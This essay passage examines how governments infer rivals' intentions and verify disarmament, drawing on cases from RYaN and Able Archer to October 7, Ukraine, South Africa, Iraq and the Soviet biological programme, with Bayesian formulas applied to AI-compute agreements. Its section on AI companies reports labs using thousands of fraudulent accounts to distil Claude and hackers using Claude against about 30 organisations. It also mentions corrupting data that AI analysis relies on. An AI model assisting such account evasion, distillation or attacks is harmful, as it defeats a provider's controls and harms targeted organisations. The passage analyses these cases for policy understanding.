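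A sceptic might answer that the 10 per cent are the most dangerous governments, since they would accept a loss now to catch their victim off guard later. AI makes this objection stronger. A country that scraps a tank factory has visibly lost something, but one that deletes a model's weights may have kept a copy. If the same model serves both attack and defence, giving it up may also be as hard for a frightened government as for an ambitious one. Signals that involve chips and buildings are therefore more credible than those that involve only files or promises.

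The two sides disagree partly because they require different degrees of certainty. Rosato disputes that great powers can reach *confident* conclusions, and a fall from 50 to 14 per cent leaves plenty of doubt. But that fall could still be enough for a government to choose an agreement over an arms race, which is all that signalling theory requires. Rosato's argument therefore defeats the claim that data can make a government certain of another state's intent, but not the claim that data can reduce its doubt enough to change its decision.

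### What leaders pay attention to

A government can also have good evidence and ignore it. The political scientist Keren Yarhi-Milo compared how British leaders and intelligence agencies judged Nazi Germany's intentions in the 1930s, and how their American counterparts judged the Soviet Union's intentions during Jimmy Carter's presidency and Ronald Reagan's second term.

Leaders relied heavily on personal impressions, particularly from meetings, and on vivid events, which they interpreted through their existing beliefs. The intelligence agencies concentrated on the adversary's armed forces and spent much of their time counting them. In the two American cases, the agencies' views of Soviet intentions did not match those of the main decision-makers. The British case is less clear, because estimates of the military balance partly matched Neville Chamberlain's policy of appeasement.

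Better data might therefore improve the agencies' reports without changing a president's mind. Linda Weissgold, who used to run the CIA's analysis, told Bajak that no president would accept "the black box just told me so" as an explanation. The agency's current leaders also say they will keep people in charge of analysis. Its deputy director, Michael Ellis, said in April 2026 that AI would not "do the thinking for our analyst", according to ExecutiveBiz.

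The Star's *CIA's chatbot stands in for world leaders* (2025) describes a tool the CIA built that lets analysts question virtual versions of foreign presidents and prime ministers. The tool may help analysts think of questions nobody had asked. It could also mislead them, because an answer in a leader's own style may leave as vivid an impression as a real conversation but contain only what the agency already knew and the model's guesses.

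### Changed minds and divided governments

Even if analysts judge a rival's intent correctly and the president believes them, their judgment can go out of date. If they are 95 per cent sure that the rival is peaceful, and there is a 10 per cent chance each year that a new leader or a crisis will change that, their confidence should fall to 69 per cent after three years (0.95 × 0.9³), which is about as long as it can take to build a data centre. A leader may also not have decided what to do yet, in which case there is no plan for the data to reveal.

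New capabilities can change what a government is willing to do even if its aims stay the same. ChinaMed (2026) presents letters to the journal *International Security* about an article that took Chinese statements as evidence of unchanging intentions. According to one letter, Beijing has become more willing to take risks as its power has grown, even if its goals have not changed. A breakthrough in AI could have the same effect on any government, including one that was sincere when it promised restraint.

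A government also does not always have a single intention. A ministry may buy chips to support industry, a general may want them for an attack plan that the president has never approved, and a spy agency may be collecting flaws in foreign software out of habit. Combined in one database, records of these activities could look like a coordinated plan that nobody had made. The data could also fail to reveal a real plan, because thousands of officials might behave peacefully if the few people planning an attack had not told them.

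Convery (2021), in *Ensuring Decision Advantage on the Future Battlefield*, expects intelligence agencies to gain an advantage by predicting an adversary's likely course of action, but warns that American commanders will find an enemy's intentions harder to grasp when it automates its command, targeting and deception. If software chooses an action in seconds, a profile of the president may be of little help in predicting it.

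### Hidden clues and planted ones

The figures so far apply only if the rival does nothing to affect the evidence. A hostile government would make the purchase in 60 per cent of cases and a peaceful one in 40, a ratio of 1.5. If the hostile government hides half of its purchases, observers will see one in only 30 per cent of cases. The ratio falls to 0.75, so a visible purchase is now slight evidence of peaceful intent. An analyst who doesn't know about the concealment will go on treating it as evidence of hostile intent.

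Zachery Tyson Brown, a former defence intelligence officer whom Bajak quotes, compares analysis to a jigsaw puzzle in which somebody keeps stealing pieces and adding others from a different puzzle. AI gives adversaries more reason to tamper with the evidence. Bresnick and Probasco (2026) argue in *The Data Is the Target* that as armed forces come to rely on AI to analyse large amounts of data, corrupting that data becomes a military strategy in itself. A state could fake the patterns that worry Neuberger once it knew which ones a rival was watching.

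Mulligan (2026), in *Espionage in Our AI Future*, imagines a country that generates ten fake phone calls for every genuine one worth intercepting. Suppose a suspicious remark in a genuine call has a ratio of 1.5, and the fakes contain such remarks as often as a peaceful government's real calls would. An eavesdropper who cannot tell them apart has to use the average:

(1.5 + 10 × 1) ÷ 11 ≈ 1.05

Ten suspicious calls would then raise the probability of a planned attack from 5 per cent to less than 8 per cent, compared with 75 per cent if the eavesdropper knew that all ten were genuine. Reaching 75 per cent would take about 90 such calls, even if every call were independent. A cleverer deceiver would fill the fake calls with reassuring remarks, and intercepting more calls could then make the estimate less accurate.

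Mulligan, who once recruited and ran agents for the CIA, concludes that human sources will become more valuable. Someone inside the ministry who knew which calls took place could restore most of the value of the recordings, even without knowing what anyone said. Mulligan argues that only human sources may be able to reveal some things, including the intentions of foreign leaders, and cites Brown's view that "no amount of data" will allow analysts to forecast truly new events.

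Those sources also have weaknesses. An official in the ministry may know nothing about a decision that five people made in another building. Mulligan also warns that an agent who has lost access, or never had any, can now use a language model to invent consistent and plausible reports, which would leave the CIA paying for more fabricated intelligence.

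## What happened when governments read intent from data

Intelligence officers can mislead their headquarters without inventing anything, as the KGB's RYaN project showed in the early 1980s. The project, named from the Russian initials for "nuclear missile attack", was an early attempt to infer a rival's intent from many small observations. Soviet intelligence officers in Western capitals reported signs of a coming nuclear attack because Moscow had ordered them to look for such signs, even when they doubted what they were reporting.

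### Counting cars at the White House

Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB, announced the effort in 1981. He told officers that their main objective was "not to miss the military preparations of the enemy", in a speech published by the National Security Archive (2018), an American group that collects declassified records. Soviet leaders remembered Germany's surprise attack in 1941, and NATO was preparing to station missiles in West Germany that Andropov believed could reach Soviet territory in about six minutes.

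The best evidence of a planned attack would have been the decision to attack, but neither the KGB nor its East German partner, the Stasi, had an agent who could report it. *Forecasting Nuclear War*, by Schaefer, Jones and Fischer, describes how the two services relied instead on things that officers could see and count. In February 1983, KGB headquarters sent its stations 20 tasks, such as estimating how much blood the blood banks held and watching the heads of churches and banks. The list later grew to 292 indicators. A German copy of the catalogue, the Stasi's *Indicators to recognize adversarial preparations for a surprise nuclear missile attack* (1984), runs to 40 pages. The signs included unusually full car parks at the White House, officials suddenly leaving dinners, and the mass slaughter of livestock.

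The Stasi reported in 1986 that it could cover 226 of the 292 indicators to some degree. But Fischer, a retired CIA officer, found no sign that either service had ranked or weighted them, or decided how many had to appear together to indicate a coming attack.

The KGB used a separate computer model that combined 40,000 weighted military, political and economic factors and expressed Soviet power as a percentage of American power. Its designers thought the Soviet Union would be safe at 60 per cent and in serious danger below 40. By 1984 the figure was 45. An American presidential advisory board described the model in a secret 1990 report, which Jones, Blanton and Harper (2015) published in *The 1983 War Scare Declassified and For Real*.

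KGB analysts used a measure of the balance of power to warn of an attack, assuming that the United States might attack once it was far enough ahead. The danger would therefore have appeared to grow whenever the American economy outpaced the Soviet one, whatever the president intended. A government that judged a rival's plans from its share of the world's AI chips would make the same assumption.

Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for Britain, called the reporting a "vicious circle". Officers had to pass on alarming information even if they doubted it. These reports alarmed headquarters, which demanded more. Because officers had to send them regardless of their doubts, the reports had a likelihood ratio close to 1, meaning that Moscow was almost as likely to receive them if there was no threat as if there was one.

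*Stasi Note on Meeting with KGB Experts on the RYAN Problem* (Wolf, 1984) records talks in which a KGB deputy director worried about being deceived by faulty indicators. Markus Wolf, who ran East Germany's foreign spies, thought RYaN was a waste of time but obeyed orders. The monthly RYaN reports continued until at least April 1989. The September 1987 report, whose title referred to signs of a sudden nuclear missile attack, noted that NATO was eliminating nuclear missiles.

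### How dangerous was Able Archer?

In November 1983 NATO held Able Archer, an annual exercise in which headquarters staff practised procedures for releasing nuclear weapons. That year they used new message formats and simulated a move through several levels of alert. Some American crews practised with realistic dummy warheads. The exercise was the last in a series that had included flying 19,000 American soldiers to Europe under radio silence. Several of these events matched signs the KGB had told its officers to look for.

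The Soviet armed forces responded by flying more than 36 intelligence missions, grounding most other military flights for a week and using helicopters to move nuclear weapons to the units that would fire them, according to the board's report. In a letter published by the National Security Archive (2025), Leonard Perroots, the American general then in charge of air force intelligence in Europe, wrote that the Soviet 4th Air Army had ordered preparations for the immediate use of nuclear weapons. He had decided not to raise the American alert in response. The board called that decision "fortuitous, if ill-informed" and concluded that the United States might have put its relations with Moscow "on a hair trigger".

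Miles disagrees in *The War Scare That Wasn't*, which draws on archives from across the former Soviet bloc. He argues that RYaN could not have set off an alarm in 1983 because it was still a research project. A month before the Able Archer exercise, the head of the KGB's foreign intelligence told the Stasi that the fundamental decisions about RYaN had yet to be made. East German officers knew the exercise's script in advance and wrote that it did not reflect NATO's real view of the world situation. Czechoslovak military intelligence wrote barely a page about the exercise. When the Politburo met four days after it ended, they discussed only domestic matters.

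The two accounts partly concern different people. There is good evidence that some Soviet air commanders prepared for war, but little that Soviet leaders expected an attack or considered striking first. More evidence about the leaders could still emerge, since many Russian records remain closed and Andropov, by then the Soviet leader, was too ill to come to the Kremlin. A later CIA study left open how much of the scare was real fear and how much Soviet officials had created or used for their own ends.

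The Soviet side also had reason for calm from two sources that were probably more informative than its monitoring of car parks. Rainer Rupp, a Stasi spy at NATO headquarters, reported no sign that the alliance was preparing for war. Soviet officers listened to the circuits that NATO would use to release nuclear weapons and believed they would recognise a real order.

RYaN failed because both its data and the KGB's interpretation of it were flawed. The KGB collected weak signs, rewarded alarming reports, and interpreted the evidence on the assumption that a stronger America would attack.

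American analysts made the opposite mistake. In May 1984 they reported that Soviet leaders did not perceive a genuine danger of imminent conflict, a conclusion the board later called overconfident. They had assumed that because the United States would never start a nuclear war, Moscow must know it. There was evidence to the contrary. From 1982 the FBI noticed that Soviet bloc spies were trying harder to get American military plans, and double agents reported a change in what their handlers wanted to know. Nobody connected this with the government's list of warning signs.

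### Israel had the plan

Israeli intelligence in 1973 also interpreted evidence through a fixed belief, which officials called the "conception". According to *AI and Intelligence Analysis* (Cooper, 2024), they believed Egypt and Syria would attack only together, and only once they had missiles that could threaten Israeli cities and airfields and Soviet air defences strong enough to counter Israel's air force. Since analysts thought these conditions had not been met, they expected no war.

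The belief was reasonable at first because it resembled what Egyptian leaders had been saying in private. Israel had learned this from Ashraf Marwan, a very good source and the son-in-law of Egypt's former president. But in October 1972 President Anwar Sadat decided to fight a limited war with the weapons Egypt already had, while Israeli analysts went on applying his old conditions for going to war.

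Israel had plenty of evidence of the new plan. Armies were massing on both fronts, and in late September King Hussein of Jordan warned the Israeli prime minister, Golda Meir. Israeli military intelligence explained the Egyptian movements as an exercise. It had correctly dismissed a similar scare that spring, which made its reassurance more believable. On the night of 5 October, Marwan warned that war would begin the next day. Israel started to mobilise its reserves in the morning, and Egypt and Syria attacked at about two in the afternoon.

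Hamas attacked Israel from Gaza on October 7, 2023, fifty years and a day after the 1973 Yom Kippur War began. About 5,500 attackers entered Israel through 114 breaches in the border fence, according to Israeli military findings reported by the news agency JNS. They killed about 1,200 people and took about 250 hostages. Israel had obtained Hamas's plan, which Israeli officers called "Jericho Wall", the year before.

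Armies write many attack plans that they never carry out, so a written plan may be weaker evidence of intent than it seems. Israeli officers took Hamas's plan for an aspiration because they thought Hamas wanted calm in Gaza and lacked the ability to carry out the attack. A sergeant in Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence service, disagreed. In an email quoted by IDA, an American defence research institute, the sergeant told senior officers that it was "no longer a plan only on paper" because Hamas had forces that had practised it.

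The sergeant's argument was good. Rehearsals take time and risk discovery, so a group that only dreams of an attack is less likely to hold them. But Hamas also had reason to train if it only wanted to look dangerous. According to Ynetnews' *'Jericho Wall'*, Hamas had also come close to carrying out the plan at least twice, in the spring of 2022 and again in 2023, but did not attack. An analyst who had raised the alarm either time would have seemed wrong, even though Hamas really was preparing to attack.

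DW reports that Hamas considered using its attack plan in May 2021, when Israeli military intelligence did not know the plan existed. In April 2022 the army still had not found the detailed version, which it obtained about a month later. An attack on either date would have succeeded largely because Israel lacked data. By October 2023 Israel had the detailed plan, so missing data could no longer be the main explanation for the attack's success.

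A panel led by the retired general Sami Turgeman reached the same conclusion in November 2025, after reviewing 25 military inquiries and interviewing 80 officials. According to the summary reported by JNS, it found that the surprise did not come from a lack of information, and that direct intelligence "could and should have led to an alert". Israel National News lists six causes from the panel's report, including a misunderstanding of the threat and a failure to deal with the plan. The panel also criticised decisions on the night before the attack. Staff had told the offices of the prime minister and defence minister about unusual developments, but the military secretaries did not wake either minister.

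The army commissioned that panel, so its findings are not a full account of what politicians knew. The Irish Times' *Netanyahu faces fresh scrutiny over pre-October 7th warnings* (2026) describes new reports of warnings received before the attack. Helm (2026) reported that Israel was still waiting for a state commission of inquiry three years after the attack, in *Will Israelis ever find out what failures led to October 7 rampage?*

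Israel had studied its 1973 intelligence failure for decades before it failed again in 2023, so knowing about a bias evidently does not remove it. Milshtein (2026), in *50 years and one day*, blames the repetition on groupthink, contempt for the enemy, and more confidence in technology than in understanding another culture. In 1973 analysts could list their enemy's conditions for going to war, and in 2023 they had the enemy's orders of attack, but both times they failed to notice that the enemy's thinking had changed.

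### What Washington and London knew about Russia

In late 2021, the United States and Britain warned their allies that Russia was likely to invade Ukraine. By the middle of February 2022, about 150,000 Russian troops were near the border, and commercial satellite pictures showed their camps. Many French, German and Ukrainian officials saw much the same build-up but doubted that a full invasion would follow. When Russia invaded on 24 February, the head of Germany's foreign intelligence service was in Kyiv and had to leave by road.

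The troops alone were weak evidence that Russia intended to invade Ukraine. Russia had massed more than 100,000 troops near Ukraine in the spring of 2021 and then withdrawn many of them. An army needs tanks and field kitchens at the border whether it plans to invade a neighbour or only to frighten it into concessions.

Some details were harder to explain as a bluff. In January 2022 Reuters reported, citing American officials, that Russia had moved blood supplies close to the front. A Ukrainian minister denied it. Blood keeps for only a few weeks, and an army on exercise needs little of it. The KGB's interest in blood banks had been reasonable, but blood stored near a field hospital is much better evidence of a planned attack than blood stored in London.

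The decisive difference was access to people making and carrying out the plans. In August 2022, after interviewing more than three dozen officials, the *Washington Post* reported that American intelligence had penetrated Russia's political leadership, spy services and armed forces at several levels. Washington and London could therefore compare what the troops were doing with what Russian planners were telling one another. They shared many of their conclusions with allies but protected their sources. Allies that remembered the false claims about Iraq's weapons in 2003 had reason to hesitate before trusting conclusions they could not check.

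The sceptics also differed in their reasoning. General Thierry Burkhard, then head of the French armed forces, told *Le Monde* in March 2022 that French services had thought the conquest of Ukraine would have a monstrous cost and that Russia had other options. They were right about the cost but wrongly assumed that Vladimir Putin saw it too. France's head of military intelligence lost his job within weeks.

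American and British officials judged Russia's intent better than its ability, and many expected Kyiv to fall within days. Intentions are therefore not always harder to know than abilities. Good sources inside a government can reveal what its leaders plan, but those leaders may themselves be wrong about what their army can do.

This is the best case for reading intent from data, and it depended heavily on secret sources. A correct forecast was possible without them, since Rhombus Power predicted the invasion early from public data. But the secret sources gave two governments enough confidence to publish their warnings before the attack.

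### Sixteen million exchanges

AI companies also have evidence about foreign organisations in the questions those organisations ask their models. On 8 September 2026, three American security agencies accused six Chinese AI companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models. Distillation, or training one model on another's outputs, is common and not in itself illegal, though leading American developers forbid customers from using it to build competing models.

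In February, Anthropic said that three Chinese laboratories had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models, an average of nearly 700 per account.

| Laboratory | Exchanges with Claude | What the questions were mainly about |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | more than 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers, rewording politically sensitive replies |
| Moonshot | more than 3.4 million | Using software tools, coding, operating a computer |
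| MiniMax | more than 13 million | Coding and using software tools |

A single request for Claude to explain its reasoning step by step looks harmless, since a student might send one. It is much harder to find an innocent explanation for hundreds of coordinated accounts sending tens of thousands of variations on that request, so the large quantity of data strengthened the inference in this case. Anthropic also used internet addresses and other technical details to link the accounts to laboratories, and in some cases to particular employees. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, nearly half of MiniMax's traffic moved to it within 24 hours.

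If Anthropic's description is accurate, the logs show what the accounts did, which abilities they targeted and how often they sent requests. The logs also support the conclusion that the laboratories wanted training data. But they do not record what happened to the answers, so an outsider cannot tell from them how much of the material went into a finished model or how much it improved that model. Outsiders also cannot examine the logs, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in the dispute and favours tighter controls on chip exports to China.

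The logs are even weaker evidence of the Chinese government's intent. DeepSeek requested inoffensive answers about dissidents and party leaders, but a purely commercial laboratory would have done the same, because any company offering a chatbot in China has to satisfy the censors. Better coding ability is useful to both a start-up and a military hacking unit. DeepSeek would therefore have asked much the same questions with or without official direction.

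According to Reuters, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique in talks in July, before the agencies made their accusation. It is standard, and American developers routinely distil their own large models into smaller ones, but that does not explain the fraudulent accounts. The accounts are good evidence that the laboratories knew Anthropic would object, since Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China. They do not show that Beijing ordered the distillation, because a company evading a supplier's ban would hide its identity with or without government orders.

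Purpose can be easier to infer from logs when they show whom the user chose to attack, because a list of victims narrows the possible motives far more than a list of coding exercises does. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies. It concluded with high confidence that a Chinese state-sponsored group was responsible, but it did not publish enough technical evidence for outsiders to check the attribution, and China denied involvement.

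Washington could have learned from Soviet spies' questions in the 1980s that Moscow was frightened. Anthropic can similarly learn from a laboratory's questions what it wants its next model to do, but in neither case do the questions show what a government would do with the result.

### What machine analysis has added

Israeli officers had already read the Jericho Wall plan, so more data and faster analysis would not have helped much. Roni Numa, the retired general who led the army's inquiry into how it handled the plan, said in July 2026 that reliance on technology was part of the problem, according to Israel National News. Cooper, an American military intelligence officer, thinks intelligence usually fails in analysis rather than collection. Cooper expects AI to help by translating foreign documents, summarising long ones and finding links a human would miss.

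Tests of forecasting provide firmer evidence than such expectations. The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which asks models and people for the probabilities of events that have not happened yet. The basic score for each answer is

(probability given − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A forecaster who gives 80 per cent to an invasion scores 0.04 if it comes and 0.64 if it does not, so lower is better. In October 2025, after adjusting for the difficulty of the questions, the institute gave its best human forecasters an average of 0.081 and the best model, GPT-4.5, an average of 0.101. Extending the trend, it expected models to draw level around November 2026.

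A model that forecasts about as well as the best people can answer thousands of questions a day, so an intelligence agency could use it to check every routine judgement its analysts make. But a model could match the best human forecasters' average score and still miss every surprise attack, because such rare events barely affect the average. If one question in 1,000 concerns a surprise attack, and the model gives it a probability of 1 per cent just before it happens, that answer scores 0.98, which is nearly the worst possible, but raises the model's average by less than 0.001.

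An agency would also struggle to test a new model on past surprise attacks. If it gave a current model the Israeli files from September 2023, the model's predictions would draw on the many accounts of the October attack in its training data. The agency would need a model trained only on text written before the attack, or cases that have stayed secret.

Cooper suggests using AI to look for flaws and inconsistencies in an assessment, which might have helped the sergeant in Unit 8200 get a hearing. But he warns that a model trained on past intelligence reports will repeat their biases. A model trained on Israel's reports from before October 2023 would have learned the assumption that Hamas did not want a war.

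## Reaching a verdict when nothing has been found

Suppose the United States and China have agreed to limit training runs. American analysts have spent a year studying satellite pictures, inspectors' reports from declared sites and messages from a few human sources, and they have found no secret programme. The president asks whether that means there isn't one.

Finding no sign of a programme is strong evidence that none exists only if the analysts would have noticed one. A driver who sees no cars in thick fog has learned little about whether the road ahead is clear.

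### What an empty search is worth

Let p be the probability of a hidden programme before the search, and d the probability that the search would find one if it existed. If the search finds nothing, the probability falls to

p(1 − d) ÷ (1 − pd)

The numerator is the probability that a programme exists and the search misses it. The denominator is the probability of finding nothing, whether or not a programme exists, ignoring false alarms for now.

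| Chance that the search would find a programme | Starting from 1% | Starting from 20% | Starting from 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9% | 18% | 89% |
| 50% | 0.5% | 11% | 82% |
| 90% | 0.1% | 2.4% | 47% |

If a government initially puts the chance of a programme at 20 per cent, a weak search that finds nothing barely changes its estimate, but a strong one can make it fairly confident that there is no programme. After the same strong search, a government that started at 90 per cent would still think a programme about as likely as not.

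In practice d is hard to estimate, partly because it depends on what the rival has built. Satellites and electricity meters that reliably reveal a large site may miss small ones. Suppose the initial 20 per cent is made up of a 10 per cent chance of one large site, which the search would find nine times in ten, and a 10 per cent chance of scattered small sites, which it would find one time in ten. If the search finds nothing, the chance of a large site falls to about 1 per cent, but the chance of small ones stays at 10 per cent.

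Repeating the same search would lower the total only from 11 to 9 per cent, because the remaining suspicion is almost entirely about sites that this search cannot detect. A different method that found either kind of site half the time would lower it to 6 per cent. The analysts should therefore spend next year's budget on methods that can find what their present ones miss, such as more informants, even if the satellites are cheaper.

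### When the alarm is false

A search can also report a programme that does not exist. If it does this with probability f, the chance that an alarm is genuine is

pd ÷ [pd + (1 − p)f]

For its high-confidence material balances, the IAEA uses a detection probability d of 90 per cent and a false-alarm probability f of 5 per cent. With these figures, if the government thought a programme 20 per cent likely before the search, an alarm would raise that to 82 per cent, but if it thought a programme 1 per cent likely, an alarm would raise that to only 15 per cent. In 1,000 searches where the initial likelihood was 1 per cent, 10 would have something to find and 9 of those would raise an alarm, but about 50 of the other 990 would raise false alarms.

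Nuclear inspectors have had false alarms of this kind. Kelley (2023), in *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament*, describes how several dust samples from Iraq picked up stray particles while the IAEA was handling them, which led to accusations of nuclear work that never happened. In South Africa, inspectors unexpectedly found highly enriched uranium at an explosives range and traced it to a workshop that had handled both natural and enriched uranium. Kelley, an American weapons engineer, took part in the inspections in both countries.

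A second alarm from an equally accurate test would raise the probability from 15 per cent to 77 per cent, provided that the two tests could not go wrong for the same reason. Sending another part of a contaminated sample to a second laboratory would not meet this condition. At a suspected computing site, inspectors might follow up an unusual electricity reading by checking chip purchases, since a cold store could explain the electricity use but not the chips.

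### South Africa opens its records

Between 1979 and 1989 South Africa secretly built six nuclear bombs and made the uranium core for a seventh. It then took them apart, and by 6 September 1991 it had melted down the last of the uranium and returned it to the state's Atomic Energy Corporation. Its safeguards agreement with the IAEA took effect ten days later. The agreement required South Africa to declare the uranium, but not to say what it had been for.

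The IAEA's members asked the agency to check whether South Africa's declaration was complete. In *South Africa's Nuclear Capabilities* (1992), IAEA inspectors reported finding "no evidence" of missing material or undeclared facilities. They had also visited Vastrap, an air force range in the Kalahari Desert, where they saw a metal building and a concrete ramp but found no evidence of nuclear tests. Nobody had tested a bomb there, but South Africa had dug two shafts for such tests, and the report does not mention the shafts.

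It does mention a discrepancy at the pilot plant that had enriched the uranium. The amount of uranium-235 fed into such a plant should equal the amount that comes out in the enriched product and depleted waste, but here the figures did not match. The plant had kept careful accounts of the product but not of the waste, which its managers thought had little financial value.

On 24 March 1993 President F. W. de Klerk told parliament about South Africa's nuclear bombs. Inspectors now had a specific account to test. They went through many thousands of records of when the pilot plant had run, when it had stopped and how much uranium it had lost to chemical reactions, and worked out how much highly enriched uranium it could have made. In the IAEA's *The Denuclearization of Africa* (1993), they wrote that it was "reasonable to conclude" that this amount matched the declared amount.

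The evidence about the bombs themselves was much thinner. Officials had finished destroying most of the secret documents the day before de Klerk's speech. They had no dismantling records for the first bomb and only brief handwritten lists for the others. Inspectors compared these lists with the serial numbers on surviving parts. South Africa also refused to discuss its foreign suppliers or the missiles and aircraft that might have carried the bombs. Kelley writes that these restrictions did not stop inspectors from settling the matter. The IAEA concluded from the transfer records that all the highly enriched uranium supplied for the bombs was back under safeguards.

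According to Kelley, it was clear within six months that South Africa had dismantled its weapons. But it took the IAEA until 2010 to reach its broader conclusion that all the country's nuclear material was in peaceful use. The Belfer Center's *Verifying the Dismantlement of South Africa's Nuclear Weapons Program* notes that this conclusion requires the Additional Protocol, which South Africa adopted only in 2002. So part of the delay was legal, but inspectors also spent years measuring waste drums and contaminated filters.

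A state that renounced a dangerous AI model could follow part of this example. If its chips had kept reliable records, inspectors could calculate what the data centre might have trained, much as they calculated the output of the enrichment plant, but they could not confirm that the state had deleted every copy of the weights. Kelley's first lesson, not to destroy evidence before anyone has analysed it, also applies. A government that wiped its training logs to look sincere would make its claim harder to check.

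### Iraq's missing weapons

Iraq also got rid of its weapons, but secretly and with few records. After the Gulf War, the UN Security Council linked the end of sanctions to Iraq's disarmament, including giving up its long-range missiles. Iraq's first nuclear declaration was a few paragraphs long and left out everything that inspectors did not already know. In the summer of 1991, Iraq destroyed most of what it had hidden.

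This made Iraq's later denials very hard to check. The Soviet Union supplied Iraq with 819 Scud missiles in the 1970s and 1980s. After Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected in 1995, Iraq admitted that it had hidden some missiles and parts after the Gulf War, but said it had destroyed them by the end of 1991. *Regime Strategic Intent* (2004), part of the report of the Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country after the American-led invasion, records that UN inspectors could not verify this claim and became warier of anything Iraq admitted.

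Braut-Hegghammer (2020), in *Cheater's Dilemma*, argues that sanctions would stay if Iraqi leaders went on denying everything, but that revealing more would confirm they had lied and make an end to sanctions less likely. Leaders also had trouble controlling their subordinates. The Belfer Center's *Cheater's Dilemma*, which introduces a talk by Braut-Hegghammer, adds that Iraqi officials behaved as if they were hiding something even after Saddam ordered full cooperation in August 1995.

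*Sanctions with Inspectors* puts more of the blame on Washington, which could not convince Baghdad that it would ever lift the sanctions. A state that expects punishment whatever it does has little reason to accept embarrassing inspections. An AI agreement could create the same problem if it offered nothing to a government that confessed to a past violation.

Inspectors returned in late 2002, and their evidence on nuclear weapons was good. Iraq cooperated extensively, inspectors seized many documents from its trading companies, and earlier water sampling across the country's rivers had shown no sign of secret plutonium production. Kelley writes that the team thoroughly documented the absence of a nuclear programme, and that the Iraq Survey Group later confirmed virtually all its findings.

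The evidence on biological weapons was much weaker. In January 2003 Hans Blix, who led the search for them, told the Security Council that Iraq claimed to have destroyed about 8,500 litres of anthrax in 1991 but had given no convincing proof. Inspectors can look for an anthrax factory, but they can hardly measure how much anthrax a state destroyed twelve years earlier.

Researchers disagree about whether Saddam deliberately left others unsure if Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. RFE/RL, an American-funded broadcaster, reported that the Survey Group's leader, Charles Duelfer, found a strategy of deliberate ambiguity meant mainly to deter Iran, and that many senior Iraqi officers did not know until late 2002 whether their country had such weapons. Kelley rejects the idea that the ambiguity was deliberate, because the Iraqi officials who dealt with inspectors said plainly that all nuclear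 work had stopped and offered full help in proving it.

Both may be partly right, since Saddam could have let his generals and Iran believe one thing while his officials told nuclear inspectors another. Duelfer's evidence came largely from prisoners who feared prosecution, and Kelley was defending the work of a team he had helped lead.

Iraq's decision to admit inspectors was one clue that did not depend on anyone's word. PBS (2004) reported that Duelfer called the decision a "key indicator" that Iraq had no large stockpiles. A government with warehouses full of weapons would have been less willing to let inspectors in. But the clue is weaker than it looks, because Iraq was facing an invasion and might have gambled on hiding a smaller stock.

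The right-hand column of the earlier table matches the American government's position on Iraq. If officials were 90 per cent sure that Iraq had weapons, even an excellent search that found none should have lowered their confidence to about 47 per cent. They could also avoid changing their minds by deciding that the weapons must be better hidden than they had thought, which means lowering d after seeing the result. To prevent this, analysts could write down before a search how likely it is to find any weapons that exist.

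Kelley recalls that Washington kept pressing inspectors to say publicly that "unsettled issues" remained. One persistent rumour was that Iraq had buried enriched uranium in unnamed graveyards. Others were that a reactor was hidden near a dam or under a housing estate, and the team brought in a dam engineer and French military divers to check them. They found nothing, but critics can invent new hiding places faster than inspectors can search them.

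Better proof that Iraq had no banned weapons might not have prevented the war. *Why Did the United States Invade Iraq?* (Stieb, 2023) divides historians into those who think the Bush administration mainly feared Iraqi weapons and terrorism and those who think it mainly wanted to preserve American dominance. Proof could have changed the decision only if the fear was genuine and was the main motive.

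Even occupying Iraq did not produce certainty. According to Britain's Iraq Inquiry, Duelfer's final report still allowed a small possibility that some weapons remained. In 2012 the IAEA concluded that Iraq had no undeclared nuclear material, but in 2014 Iraq reported nearly 40 kg of uranium compounds at Mosul that the agency apparently had not known about. The IAEA's conclusion was therefore literally wrong, although 40 kg of such compounds is far short of a bomb programme.

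### A treaty with no inspectors

The Soviet Union helped draft the Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975 and has never had inspectors. By then the Soviets had begun to expand their biological weapons work through Biopreparat, a network of supposedly civilian institutes. The whole programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people.

In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The United States asked for an explanation the following March, and the Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. Some American scientists accepted this explanation, which was plausible because anthrax also infects livestock. Boris Yeltsin admitted the military's responsibility in 1992. Two years later a team led by the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson showed that most of the victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind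 of the laboratory.

In 1981 the United States also accused the Soviet Union and its allies of using poisons in South-East Asia. Meselson and others concluded that much of the supposed poison was bee droppings. Within two years, Washington had made one true accusation and one that was probably false, and the convention gave other governments no way to tell them apart. Governments could complain to the Security Council, but Moscow had a veto there.

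Outsiders learned the scale of the programme mainly from people who had worked in it. Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran an institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in October 1989. American and British experts visited several Biopreparat sites in January 1991. Without Pasechnik, they would hardly have known where to go or what to ask, and their hosts gave evasive answers.

| | South Africa, 1991–93 | Iraq, 2002–03 | Soviet Union, 1975–89 |
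|---|---|---|---|
| What was true | It had dismantled its bombs | It had no stockpiles | It had a large secret programme |
| Access | Almost any site inspectors asked to see | Wide, under threat of invasion | None |
| Best evidence | Uranium and the records of the plant that enriched it | Strong on nuclear work, weak on destroyed germs and chemicals | An accident and a defector |
| What other governments believed | The bombs were gone | They disagreed, and some went to war | They disagreed |

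South Africa's claim was easier to believe than Iraq's, partly because inspectors could weigh the uranium and partly because South Africa had confessed. A government that says it once had six bombs gives inspectors dates, places and quantities to check, which they lack when a government says it never had any. In 2003, Libya similarly handed over bomb drawings that Western intelligence had not known about. A state that volunteers more than its rivals know is less likely to be hiding something else, though it may be giving up one secret to protect another.

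An AI agreement without inspections would resemble the Soviet case. Ten years without any sign of a forbidden model would be very weak evidence that a rival didn't have one, because the model might have left no trace that outsiders could see.

### Three visits or seven

A government cannot calculate how much doubt to accept. In 1963, Moscow proposed three test-ban inspections a year and Washington proposed seven. Daley points out that both numbers were political judgements about how much uncertainty was tolerable, and that neither came from a technical expert.

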